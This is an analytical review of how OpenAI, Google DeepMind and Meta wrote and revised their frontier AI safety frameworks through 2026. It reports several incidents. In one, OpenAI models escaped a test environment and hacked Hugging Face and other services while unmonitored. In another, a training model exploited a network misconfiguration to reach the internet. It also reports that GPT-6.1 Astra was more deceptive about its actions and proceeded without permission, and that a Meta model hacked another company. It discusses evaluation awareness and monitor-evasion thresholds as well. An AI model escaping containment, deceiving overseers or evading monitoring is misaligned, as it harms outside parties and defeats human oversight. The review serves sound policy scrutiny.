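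OpenAI accepts that even a careful test can miss some abilities, and calls any single round of tests a lower bound on what a model can do. But a company deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound. The critical commentary suggests adding a safety buffer to the test results to allow for what better testing would find, and points out that OpenAI does not mention one.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that some employees' use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Iterative deployment is supposed to work this way, except that here the company learned from internal use, before the model had passed a test that could detect the problem.

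The other failure was more serious. OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

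This problem affects the framework's logic as well as its execution. If staff choose safeguards according to how capable they think a model is, underestimating it can leave it without the safeguards it needs. Testing can also be dangerous. To find a model's full abilities, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools. For hacking, that means assembling the most dangerous version of the system before the results have triggered any new safeguards.

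OpenAI had partly foreseen this. Version 2 covers significant agents that only employees use, and the critical commentary praises it for addressing misaligned models inside the company. OpenAI also warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might bypass its sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. But during development, OpenAI's own forecasts of the danger largely determined whether the framework applied to a model.

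OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its better answer is to change what triggers monitoring, which Constantin reports is now required for all reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) on models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. Staff no longer have to find a specific danger before monitoring starts. This addresses the July failure more directly than another hacking test would, although someone still has to judge correctly which models are that capable.

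### A Critical model before the new rules

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. That description is odd, because version 2 had changed the levels, the criteria and the reports only sixteen months before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the need better, saying that the company wanted a broader approach than the current framework, with stronger evidence throughout training that models behave as intended. OpenAI kept the principle of matching safeguards to observed danger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, as saying that the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

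Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026, and it has kept using the old levels. In November it also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

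OpenAI can argue that it kept its commitment. It only expected to make the update, but it was bound to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. It had already stopped the Astra work that fell short of its tighter security rules, and its September announcement has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. OpenAI had also made the Critical level easier to reach. In the beta, a model could qualify by finding and exploiting flaws across all software projects, while version 2 requires this only for many well-defended critical systems. Astra might therefore not have counted as Critical under the beta.

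The rule itself is the problem because it let OpenAI wait until it already had a Critical model to decide what Critical safeguards were. Amodei argued for committing in advance to avoid that position. The delay also affects OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is based on the Preparedness Framework.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

The beta assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run tests, monitor and forecast risks, and compile the findings in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams.

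OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin, who had published her own article before asking OpenAI for comment, added the denial and acknowledged that she should have asked first.

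Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle the separate risks, so they are partly arguing about what counts as a team. The arrangement could work well, since specialists sit closer to the people who build the models. But some dangers span several categories, so whether Jain's group can assess them together matters more than what OpenAI calls the group. The escape in July, for example, involved hacking, autonomy and weak containment, and a specialist in any one of these could have missed how they combined.

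### From capability tests to safety cases

In September OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Version 2 already required the company to make something like this argument when it released a High model. On 29 September OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning.

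The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of the guidelines. The first is alignment training, in which developers should avoid rewarding a model for completing a task by cheating. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this awareness blocks further progress. The second is containment. Developers should have models from frontier training runs attack the sandboxes that will hold them, and close any gaps the models find. The third is monitoring, with records that nobody can alter and alerts that automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

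A capability test can justify going ahead because it found no danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons for believing that the system is safe, so a lack of evidence counts against continuing. This moves OpenAI considerably closer to precaution, though it still talks about evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the proposal would be enough but considers it far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implements it.

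OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the rest of a model's life. During research, models stay in sandboxes without live internet access. Employees then use them for practical work during internal deployment, and customers get them in external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. Early on, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies most on containment and monitoring. Later, when the model has wider access, the company depends more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the product.

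This design recognizes that a model can do damage inside the company, which is the main lesson of July. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. But while version 2 made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards were sufficient before a release, OpenAI now writes only that the group "may" review its determinations. Reviewing a model at every stage is a weaker check if the people who want it to advance can also conduct the review.

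Shortly before the September proposal, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the model was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead without asking permission. Neither problem involves crossing a capability threshold, so the older process might not have caught them. But a safety test is easier to follow when the model is also a worse product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision normal and said that the model would not have been good for users.

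OpenAI has been less successful at containing its models. On 20 September, weeks after the company had tightened controls on its research systems, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network setting and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November post. It has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This should limit the damage if OpenAI misjudges a model's capabilities, as long as someone notices the problem in time to give the order.

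### A common yardstick

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond each limit, and could raise the limits as safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

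OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and is much more general than the thresholds in version 2. A low perplexity means that a model predicts well, but it does not show whether the model can make a weapon or break into a server. The advantage is that developers would not have to foresee each danger, which they failed to do in July.

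According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Missing the gains from reasoning is a particular problem, because OpenAI's stated reason in 2025 for needing faster tests was advances in reasoning.

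## Google DeepMind's presentation of its framework as exploratory research

Google DeepMind has claimed less for its framework than Anthropic or OpenAI has for theirs. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a seven-page technical report from May 2024, calls the approach "exploratory and based on preliminary research". The company expected the framework to change substantially and hoped the underlying research would contribute to and benefit from a broader scientific conversation.

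Dragan and colleagues made the same argument in the launch post. They considered the dangers to be beyond the models of the day, which gave the company time to experiment. They also tied the framework to a research programme, in which Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team had built tests for dangerous abilities and tried them on the company's best models. The team's paper on the tests describes ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and includes predictions by expert forecasters. A company that sees its framework as part of this research can defend it roughly as a scientist defends a working paper, as the best account available for now and open to correction by colleagues.

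### Working back from the harm

The framework's central concept is the Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google DeepMind's name for a capability threshold. To define a CCL, staff choose a dangerous field, identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm in it, and determine the minimal set of abilities the model would need to do so.

Google DeepMind reasoned that amateurs cannot use many harmful biological agents because they do not know which ones are dangerous, or how to obtain and misuse them. A model could remove that obstacle by suggesting plausible attack strategies or giving detailed instructions. It therefore reaches the critical capability level (CCL) when it helps a non-expert develop known biological threats significantly more than other means would. Experts already have much of this knowledge, so version 1.0 has a separate level for models that help people with doctorates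 develop new threats.

This is a sensible way to find a threshold because it looks for what a path to harm requires. If an attack requires advice that the model cannot give, nobody has to estimate how many amateurs would attempt one. But the threshold may be wrong if the list of paths is incomplete, and a new model may make possible a path that nobody has thought of. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind changed "main paths" to "main foreseeable paths". It added that it had chosen its levels conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

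A model could also cross a critical capability level (CCL) between tests. Google DeepMind planned to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in a model's effective compute, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is a single measure that combines computing power, the size of the model and its data, and improvements in algorithms. A sixfold increase corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. To catch a model in time, the company wanted "early warning evaluations" that were easier than reaching the CCL itself. It had to be confident that a model would pass them before the model came within one testing interval of the CCL.

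### The case for promising little

There is a good argument for Google DeepMind's decision to present its framework as exploratory. An if-then commitment implies that the developer can recognise the dangerous ability and that the safeguard will work, and in 2024 nobody knew enough about either. The highest level of deployment safeguards in version 1.0 would prevent anyone from using a dangerous capability at all, but Google DeepMind admitted that how to achieve this was an open research problem. If it had committed to that level of protection at some threshold, it would have been promising safeguards that had not yet been invented.

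Anthropic's missed promise to define ASL-4 supports this view, as does how quickly Google DeepMind's own ideas changed. Within nine months, Google DeepMind had removed autonomy (a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself) from its list of misuse risks. It had concluded that this risk needed no heightened deployment safeguards and that its new section on misalignment covered most of the rest. If the 2024 text had been binding, the company would have had to build safeguards it no longer thought necessary or break its word. Breaking promises also makes outsiders less likely to trust later ones.

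A developer that admits it may be wrong is easier to correct, and Google DeepMind credits METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Safety Institute, among others, with input on version 2.0 of its framework.

The argument covers only promises that depend on unsettled science. Google DeepMind did not need to know how dangerous its next model would be to promise that it would test the model before release, publish the results by a fixed date, or name the people who could stop the launch. Scientists also try to state a hypothesis precisely enough that it can be proved wrong. If the framework is research, its thresholds should become more exact as the research advances.

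### Whether Google DeepMind could break version 1.0

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework often uses the word "aim" and never uses "commit". A common objection is that this left the company with nothing to breach. Some form of "aim" appears seven times in the report, including where Google DeepMind says when it will implement the framework and how often it will run its tests. In the launch post, Dragan and colleagues use "commit" only when discussing Google's general AI Principles.

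The conclusion goes a little too far, because Google DeepMind also made what is recognisably an if-then commitment, regardless of the verbs it used. It wrote that it "will" draw up a response plan when a model passes the early warning tests. If the right safeguards were not ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security.

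The bigger weakness was that the framework did not yet define "appropriate" safeguards. Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards, but left matching these levels to CCLs for future work. An outsider therefore could not have shown that the company had fallen short of the appropriate safeguards.

Version 2.0 largely fixed this for security by recommending a security level for each misuse threshold. It also weakened the language about pausing, saying only that a response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has no such sentence. It lists conditions for accepting a model's risk, and Google can release a model that has reached a CCL to outside users only after an internal body approves the safety case. This release rule is firmer than the one in version 1.0. However,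 for misuse risks, the requirement for adequate deployment safeguards explicitly does not apply to further development, so Google can keep improving a model that it cannot yet release.

### How the framework changed over four versions

Google DeepMind still uses research language in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, but it now calls much less of the framework "exploratory". In version 3.1 (2026), it applies the word only to harmful manipulation.

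| Version | Description of the whole framework | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "exploratory and based on preliminary research" | Seven CCLs covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "exploratory and based on early research" | Recommended security for each misuse CCL; safety cases; an exploratory section on models that deliberately undermine human control |
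| 3.0, September 2025 | "based on early and evolving research" | A CCL for harmful manipulation; conditions for accepting risk; review of some large internal deployments |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "based on early and evolving research" | Tracked Capability Levels; a higher security standard; a glossary |

Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest version on its website in July 2026 and used its categories in a safety report that October. On the website, the company calls the framework "a rigorous, proactive system designed to keep our AI models safe" rather than early research, and so makes a much larger claim for it.

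The additions in version 3.0 reflect wider worries about what models might do. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that the new manipulation threshold concerns models that could be misused to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Version 3.0 also extends safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of models that are advanced enough at AI research. The company is likely to use such models in its own development work.

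Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and cover harm that is significant but not severe. One is for CBRN weapons. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, is for models that understand their circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. When a model reaches a TCL, Google assesses and reduces the risk in proportion, so it no longer has to wait for the model to reach a CCL. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of GovAI, calls this good practice that other companies should consider. But it finds that the framework does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice, and that the definition of the stealth level is vague.

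The stealth level is the best example of exploratory work turning into a rule. Its definition is nearly identical to that of a level in versions 2.0 and 3.0, which Google DeepMind called "illustrative only" in September 2025. Seven months later, reaching it triggered regular risk assessments. But the earlier versions also had a second level, for models that could undermine human control even while someone monitored their reasoning. Google DeepMind had no safeguard for that level, described it as future work, and removed it in version 3.1.

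The higher security standard, Security Level 2+, builds on the second of five levels that RAND, a research organisation, defines by the strength of attacker each should withstand. Google adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for example through background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and a round-the-clock search for intruders. The GovAI reviewer describes the standard as a commitment, but the framework only recommends it. Google can also accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same level.

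The thresholds have become less exact. For the first level in machine-learning research, version 1.0 gave the example of a model that sped up algorithmic progress threefold. Version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and since version 3.0 the text has referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 2.0 also set a cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost or resources needed for a serious attack. The threshold that replaced it depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale".

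The old numbers gave outsiders something to check, though Google DeepMind could argue, perhaps rightly, that they were guesses and that expected harm is what matters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists in its contents the finding of "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but a reader of the framework cannot tell how much acceleration would have counted as significant. Google DeepMind also removed the level for helping experts create new biological threats after version 1.0. It explained in version 2.0 why it had removed autonomy, but gave no reason for this change.

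### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer summarises a model's tests. In early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said this was an experimental release meant to gather feedback. She said the company had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April.

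In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, and TIME reported it. The complaint was largely about publishing, and the signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Much of its reply, though, was about testing. It said its models went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders.

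The Seoul text does not clearly settle the dispute, because its promise of public reporting has no deadline and is not tied to releases. The parliamentarians had a strong argument about the promise's purpose, since a report on a model's dangers is most useful when people start using the model. Members of the public can misuse a model even if its release is called experimental.

Google DeepMind's own framework gave them even less support. Under version 2.0, which was in force at the time, the company only "intended" to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. Only models that had reached a Critical Capability Level needed an internal body to approve a safety case before "general availability", which a footnote defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. An experimental release could fall outside that definition even if anyone could sign up. Google DeepMind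 aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk, but did not promise the public a report on any model.

The delay therefore did not violate the framework, which is largely what one would expect if the objection about "aim" and "commit" is right. The parliamentarians had to rely on a promise Google had made elsewhere. Immature science does not explain the gap, because Google did not need a better theory of risk to publish the results it already had on the day of release.

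Google DeepMind closed part of this gap less than a month after the letter. Version 3.0 requires approval of the safety case before any "external deployment", so the requirement no longer depends on whether Google considers a release experimental. The letter may not have caused the change, since the revision was probably already well under way. Version 3.1 allows an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk.

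Google DeepMind's reporting has improved more than its written promises have. The company published a separate assessment, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), with its next major model. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the October 2026 report on that model runs to 217 pages. He quotes Google's explanation that handling the risks of rapidly advancing models requires more transparency and accountability to the public. But version 3.1 of the framework still contains no promise to publish such reports, so Google could stop publishing them without breaching it.

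### An exploratory document with legal duties

A company can reasonably publish tentative research and revise it later. It is harder to treat a document as tentative when the law requires the company to follow it, as California's Senate Bill 53 now does. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations, but Google DeepMind appears to use the same framework for both purposes. Version 3.0 even adopted the language of European law in its section on updates, where Google DeepMind promised to assess whether the framework was appropriate for managing "systemic risk". (Version 3.1 replaced the phrase with "significant and severe risk".)

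The GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomes the single document, which makes it harder for Google to hold itself to one standard in public and a lower one in law. But a precise threshold that turns out to be wrong is useful in a research paper and a liability in a document that a regulator can enforce, so drafters have an incentive to use safer phrases like "severe scale." That incentive may not be why Google dropped the numbers, since version 3.0 came out before the California law took effect, but it gives Google a reason not to bring them back.

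Calling the framework exploratory still fits the state of the science. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the TCL for stealth. Argon is also much better than earlier Gemini models at recognising when someone is testing it, which makes its test results harder to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He finds the three leading companies' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

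The "exploratory" label fits internal governance much less well, because a company does not need research to decide who approves its plans. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve a response plan and assigned one of them, the AGI Safety Council, to periodically review the framework's implementation. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and describes the company's internal structure in a single paragraph that names no one. As the GovAI reviewer points out, the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

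## Meta's case that a safety framework is compatible with releasing model weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their best models closed and treat theft of the weights as a serious danger. When Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, it was releasing the weights of its best models, the Llama series, so that anyone could download, run and modify them. This practice is known as open-weight release, though Meta usually calls it open source.

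Meta argued in its launch post that open models give people expensive technology for free, so that more of them can compete and invent. It also said that open-sourcing AI is "not optional; it is essential" for keeping America ahead in technology, economic growth and security. Finally, on safety, it argued that outsiders can examine an open model and find faults that its developer missed.

Only the last of these is a reason to think open release is safe. The others are reasons to want it, and would apply equally to a dangerous model. Meta therefore needed a way to identify models it should not release openly, and its framework does this by weighing a model's benefits against a short list of catastrophes. OpenAI's framework has a similar role, but OpenAI by default releases products it can still change or withdraw.

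### From catastrophic outcomes to a release decision

The framework, which Meta (2025) calls "outcomes-led", starts from six catastrophes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. They include the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network and the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with little or moderate skill. An outcome qualifies if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (nobody could bring it about with existing tools) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI published a very similar list of criteria two months later.

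For each catastrophic outcome, Meta's staff write threat scenarios that describe an essential step toward it. In one scenario, a small cell of unskilled people becomes able to complete complex laboratory work. Staff then list the abilities a model would need to make this possible, such as graduate-level biology and skill at explaining technical material to beginners, and test the model for them. Meta reasons that if the model cannot enable the scenario, that step remains blocked and the catastrophe cannot follow.

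The results put the model at one of three levels:

| Level | Test in the 2025 framework | Who may use the model | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards carrying out a threat scenario | Depends on the release plan | Release |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to enable any scenario | A core research team | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | A small number of experts | Stop development |

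Meta's pause at the critical level may be short. During it, Meta checks whether another barrier still stands between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds a scenario to the framework and can move the model down to High. This is logical, because each scenario covers only part of the path to catastrophe. But it also means that Meta would revise its rules just after a model had reached the critical level, when Meta has the most reason to find them too strict.

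Meta set no numerical threshold for "significant uplift" because it considered the science of testing too weak to support one, so senior staff decide what counts as significant. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Meta's document at the time for giving no details on risk assessment.

### How "uniquely" can change the verdict

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked what "uniquely" would mean if another model, or a small group of human experts, could enable the same attack. Under the framework's appendix, a model uniquely enables a scenario only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", which largely answers the question. So a second model with the same abilities is enough to keep the first out of the critical level.

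That alone would not make the model releasable, because the High level has a different test. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models", so rival models also lower the uplift measured at that level.

Anthropic's trial of written weapons plans shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose Meta had built a model exactly as capable as Claude Opus 4 and got the same scores, 25% with only the internet and 63% with the model, an uplift of about 2.5 times. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.7 times, which implies an average score of about 43%. If a model like Sonnet 4 already exists, Meta's control group may use it, which raises the baseline to about 43% and reduces the uplift to about 1.5 times. An assessor could easily call 2.5 significant and 1.5 insignificant, in which case Meta could publish the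 weights only under the second comparison, even though the model's capabilities are the same in both.

There is a good argument for counting existing tools, since withholding a model protects nobody if attackers already have an equivalent, and it deprives everyone else of a useful model. But the argument holds only if the tools are equivalent. Anthropic sells Sonnet 4 with trained refusals and can close a customer's account, while someone who has downloaded Meta's weights faces neither obstacle. A closed model should therefore count for much less in the baseline than an open one.

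The baseline also changes over time, because each model that Meta or a rival publishes becomes an existing tool for the next comparison. A series of releases could therefore take unskilled users from harmless to dangerous without any single release looking significant. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind avoids it by comparing its models with a world without generative AI.

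### Why the assessment has to be right before release

Once Meta publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have made, and users can train away the model's refusals. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on what Meta concludes before release, whereas Anthropic can fix its filters after someone finds a way around them.

The safeguards Meta listed in 2025 offer limited control once the weights are public. Misuse filters work only if the people running the model choose to use them. Sanctions screening and geographic blocks may slow the first downloads, but they do not control later copies. The effects of safety training are part of the weights, but users can undo them. Staged release gives the rest of the world useful time to prepare, but the weights still become public. Meta named better monitoring of open models after release as a subject for future research.

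This also limits the argument about outside testing. Researchers can study an open model without its developer's permission, which is an advantage over closed models, where outsiders mostly test by invitation. However, finding a fault after release helps Meta with its next model but does not fix the copies already in circulation. Meta could get part of this benefit by giving the weights to a range of outside researchers before release, though fewer people would test the model.

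A safety framework is still compatible in principle with releasing model weights. Meta judges each model in its "proposed deployment context", so it could find a model acceptable as a closed product but not as a download. But an open model needs a larger margin of safety, because the judgement must still hold after people invent new tools and training methods. In 2025 Meta promised to test with the tools in "the current ecosystem" and did not mention a safety margin.

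### Loss of control and the 2026 rewrite

The Center for AI Policy also objected that the framework covered only misuse, at a time when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend. Meta had explained in the framework that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might never pose. That is a fair way to set priorities, but in the same month Google DeepMind added a section, labelled exploratory, on models that undermine human control.

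Meta changed its position fourteen months later, when its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the earlier document and added loss of control as a third risk domain. This domain covers cases where Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment, because new abilities arrive faster than tests or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It also covers cases where a model evades or disables the systems that monitor it. Meta explained in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that more advanced models called for tests of how they perform with greater autonomy.

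Some of the new thresholds are unusually exact. If a model solves at least 75% of simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High pending harder tests. Meta also defines AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", the phrase Google DeepMind adopted when it dropped its own numerical criteria. Progress counts as accelerating if, in several fields, models reach the top of new tests within six months of publication, and do so on at least two recent tests per field within eighteen months.

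#### A broader test, with two baselines

The main standard is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it is "a material factor". A model can be a material factor even if others could do the same job, so the change addresses most of the objection to "uniquely". Meta also changed its "net new" criterion, and the baseline is now what people could do without general-purpose AI.

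The older approach remains in two places, though. First, a planned deployment reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Second, the definition of an uplift study still gives the control group access to existing AI models, which conflicts with the new "net new" criterion. Meta does not explain which comparison applies in close cases.

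Meta also changed the responses, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It relaxed the rules less than these labels suggest. Meta could always release a High model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and at the critical level it still promises to continue development only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. The clearer change is that Meta removed its 2025 statement that it intended to keep releasing models openly. The change log does not mention the removal.

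#### Tests for models that users can retrain

Meta now assumes attackers will retrain the model, which is the most important improvement for open release. Before publishing weights, staff must train the model further in the dangerous fields to estimate the most it could do. They must also test its safeguards against people who can retrain it. If Meta later opens a model it first released as closed, it must update its safety report.

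Other parts of the framework fit open models less well. Meta's example of what it would accept on biological weapons is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. The 40% figure is not reassuring even for a closed product, and for an open one it means little unless Meta measures it after someone has tried to train the refusals away. Meta does allow for stricter limits in riskier deployments.

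Meta also writes that loss of control may be about equally likely in any type of deployment. This is hard to accept, because Meta treats losing the ability to monitor a model as a catastrophic outcome, and it cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's computer.

### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after the date on the new framework, without releasing the model's weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promising that the Muse family would also include new open-source models.

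Zuckerberg had signalled this in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. Shortly before the launch, unnamed sources said in Axios' *Scoop* that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and to make sure that open versions did not add new levels of risk. Meta expected some of its largest models to stay closed. Axios interpreted this as a hedge that would let Meta keep its biggest models closed wherever they gave it a competitive edge.

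Meta did not attribute the decision to its framework. When it explained the new rules in April, it said the same standards applied to open and closed models, and it reported no finding that Spark's weights were too dangerous to publish. Business reasons therefore seem a more likely explanation, though Meta still had to meet its safety conditions.

The safety testing would have given Meta a decent reason to wait before releasing the model's weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* discloses that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed, meaning that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Meta's own follow-up found that this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Keeping the model closed lets Meta watch real use and correct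 what the tests missed, whereas releasing the weights would have forced it to rely on those tests alone.

### From American leadership to the balance of power

In August 2026 Zuckerberg made a new argument for openness in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. His main concern was now the concentration of power. He argued that a handful of companies should not control advanced AI, and that centralisation could itself harm safety, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He still made the national argument, saying he wanted American open models to be the best in the world and asking Washington to remove obstacles to them, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*.

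This argument is better than the one from February 2025 because it identifies a danger in keeping models closed. If concentrated power is a serious risk, a cautious company cannot simply keep every model closed. But the April framework has no way to weigh that risk, since concentration is not among its catastrophic outcomes and Meta admits that quantifying benefits is "an imperfect science". The argument also suits Meta commercially, because its rivals earn more from selling access to closed models. Its timing was awkward too. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that it came days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

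Alongside the essay, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta had launched Spark 1.2 as a closed model only five days earlier. If Meta had closed it because the weights were dangerous, it is unlikely to have fixed the problem in five days. Meta had more probably always planned to open a version after further work.

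Under Meta's April framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to approve a deployment. Under a change Meta announced, its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review compliance with them, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. This oversight matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the board cannot order a correction after the weights are published.

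### Zuckerberg's case against a common slowdown

In September, after Amodei called on developers to slow down together, Zuckerberg replied that each company already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. As an example, he said Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). This position was consistent with Meta's earlier refusal to sign the EU's code of practice.

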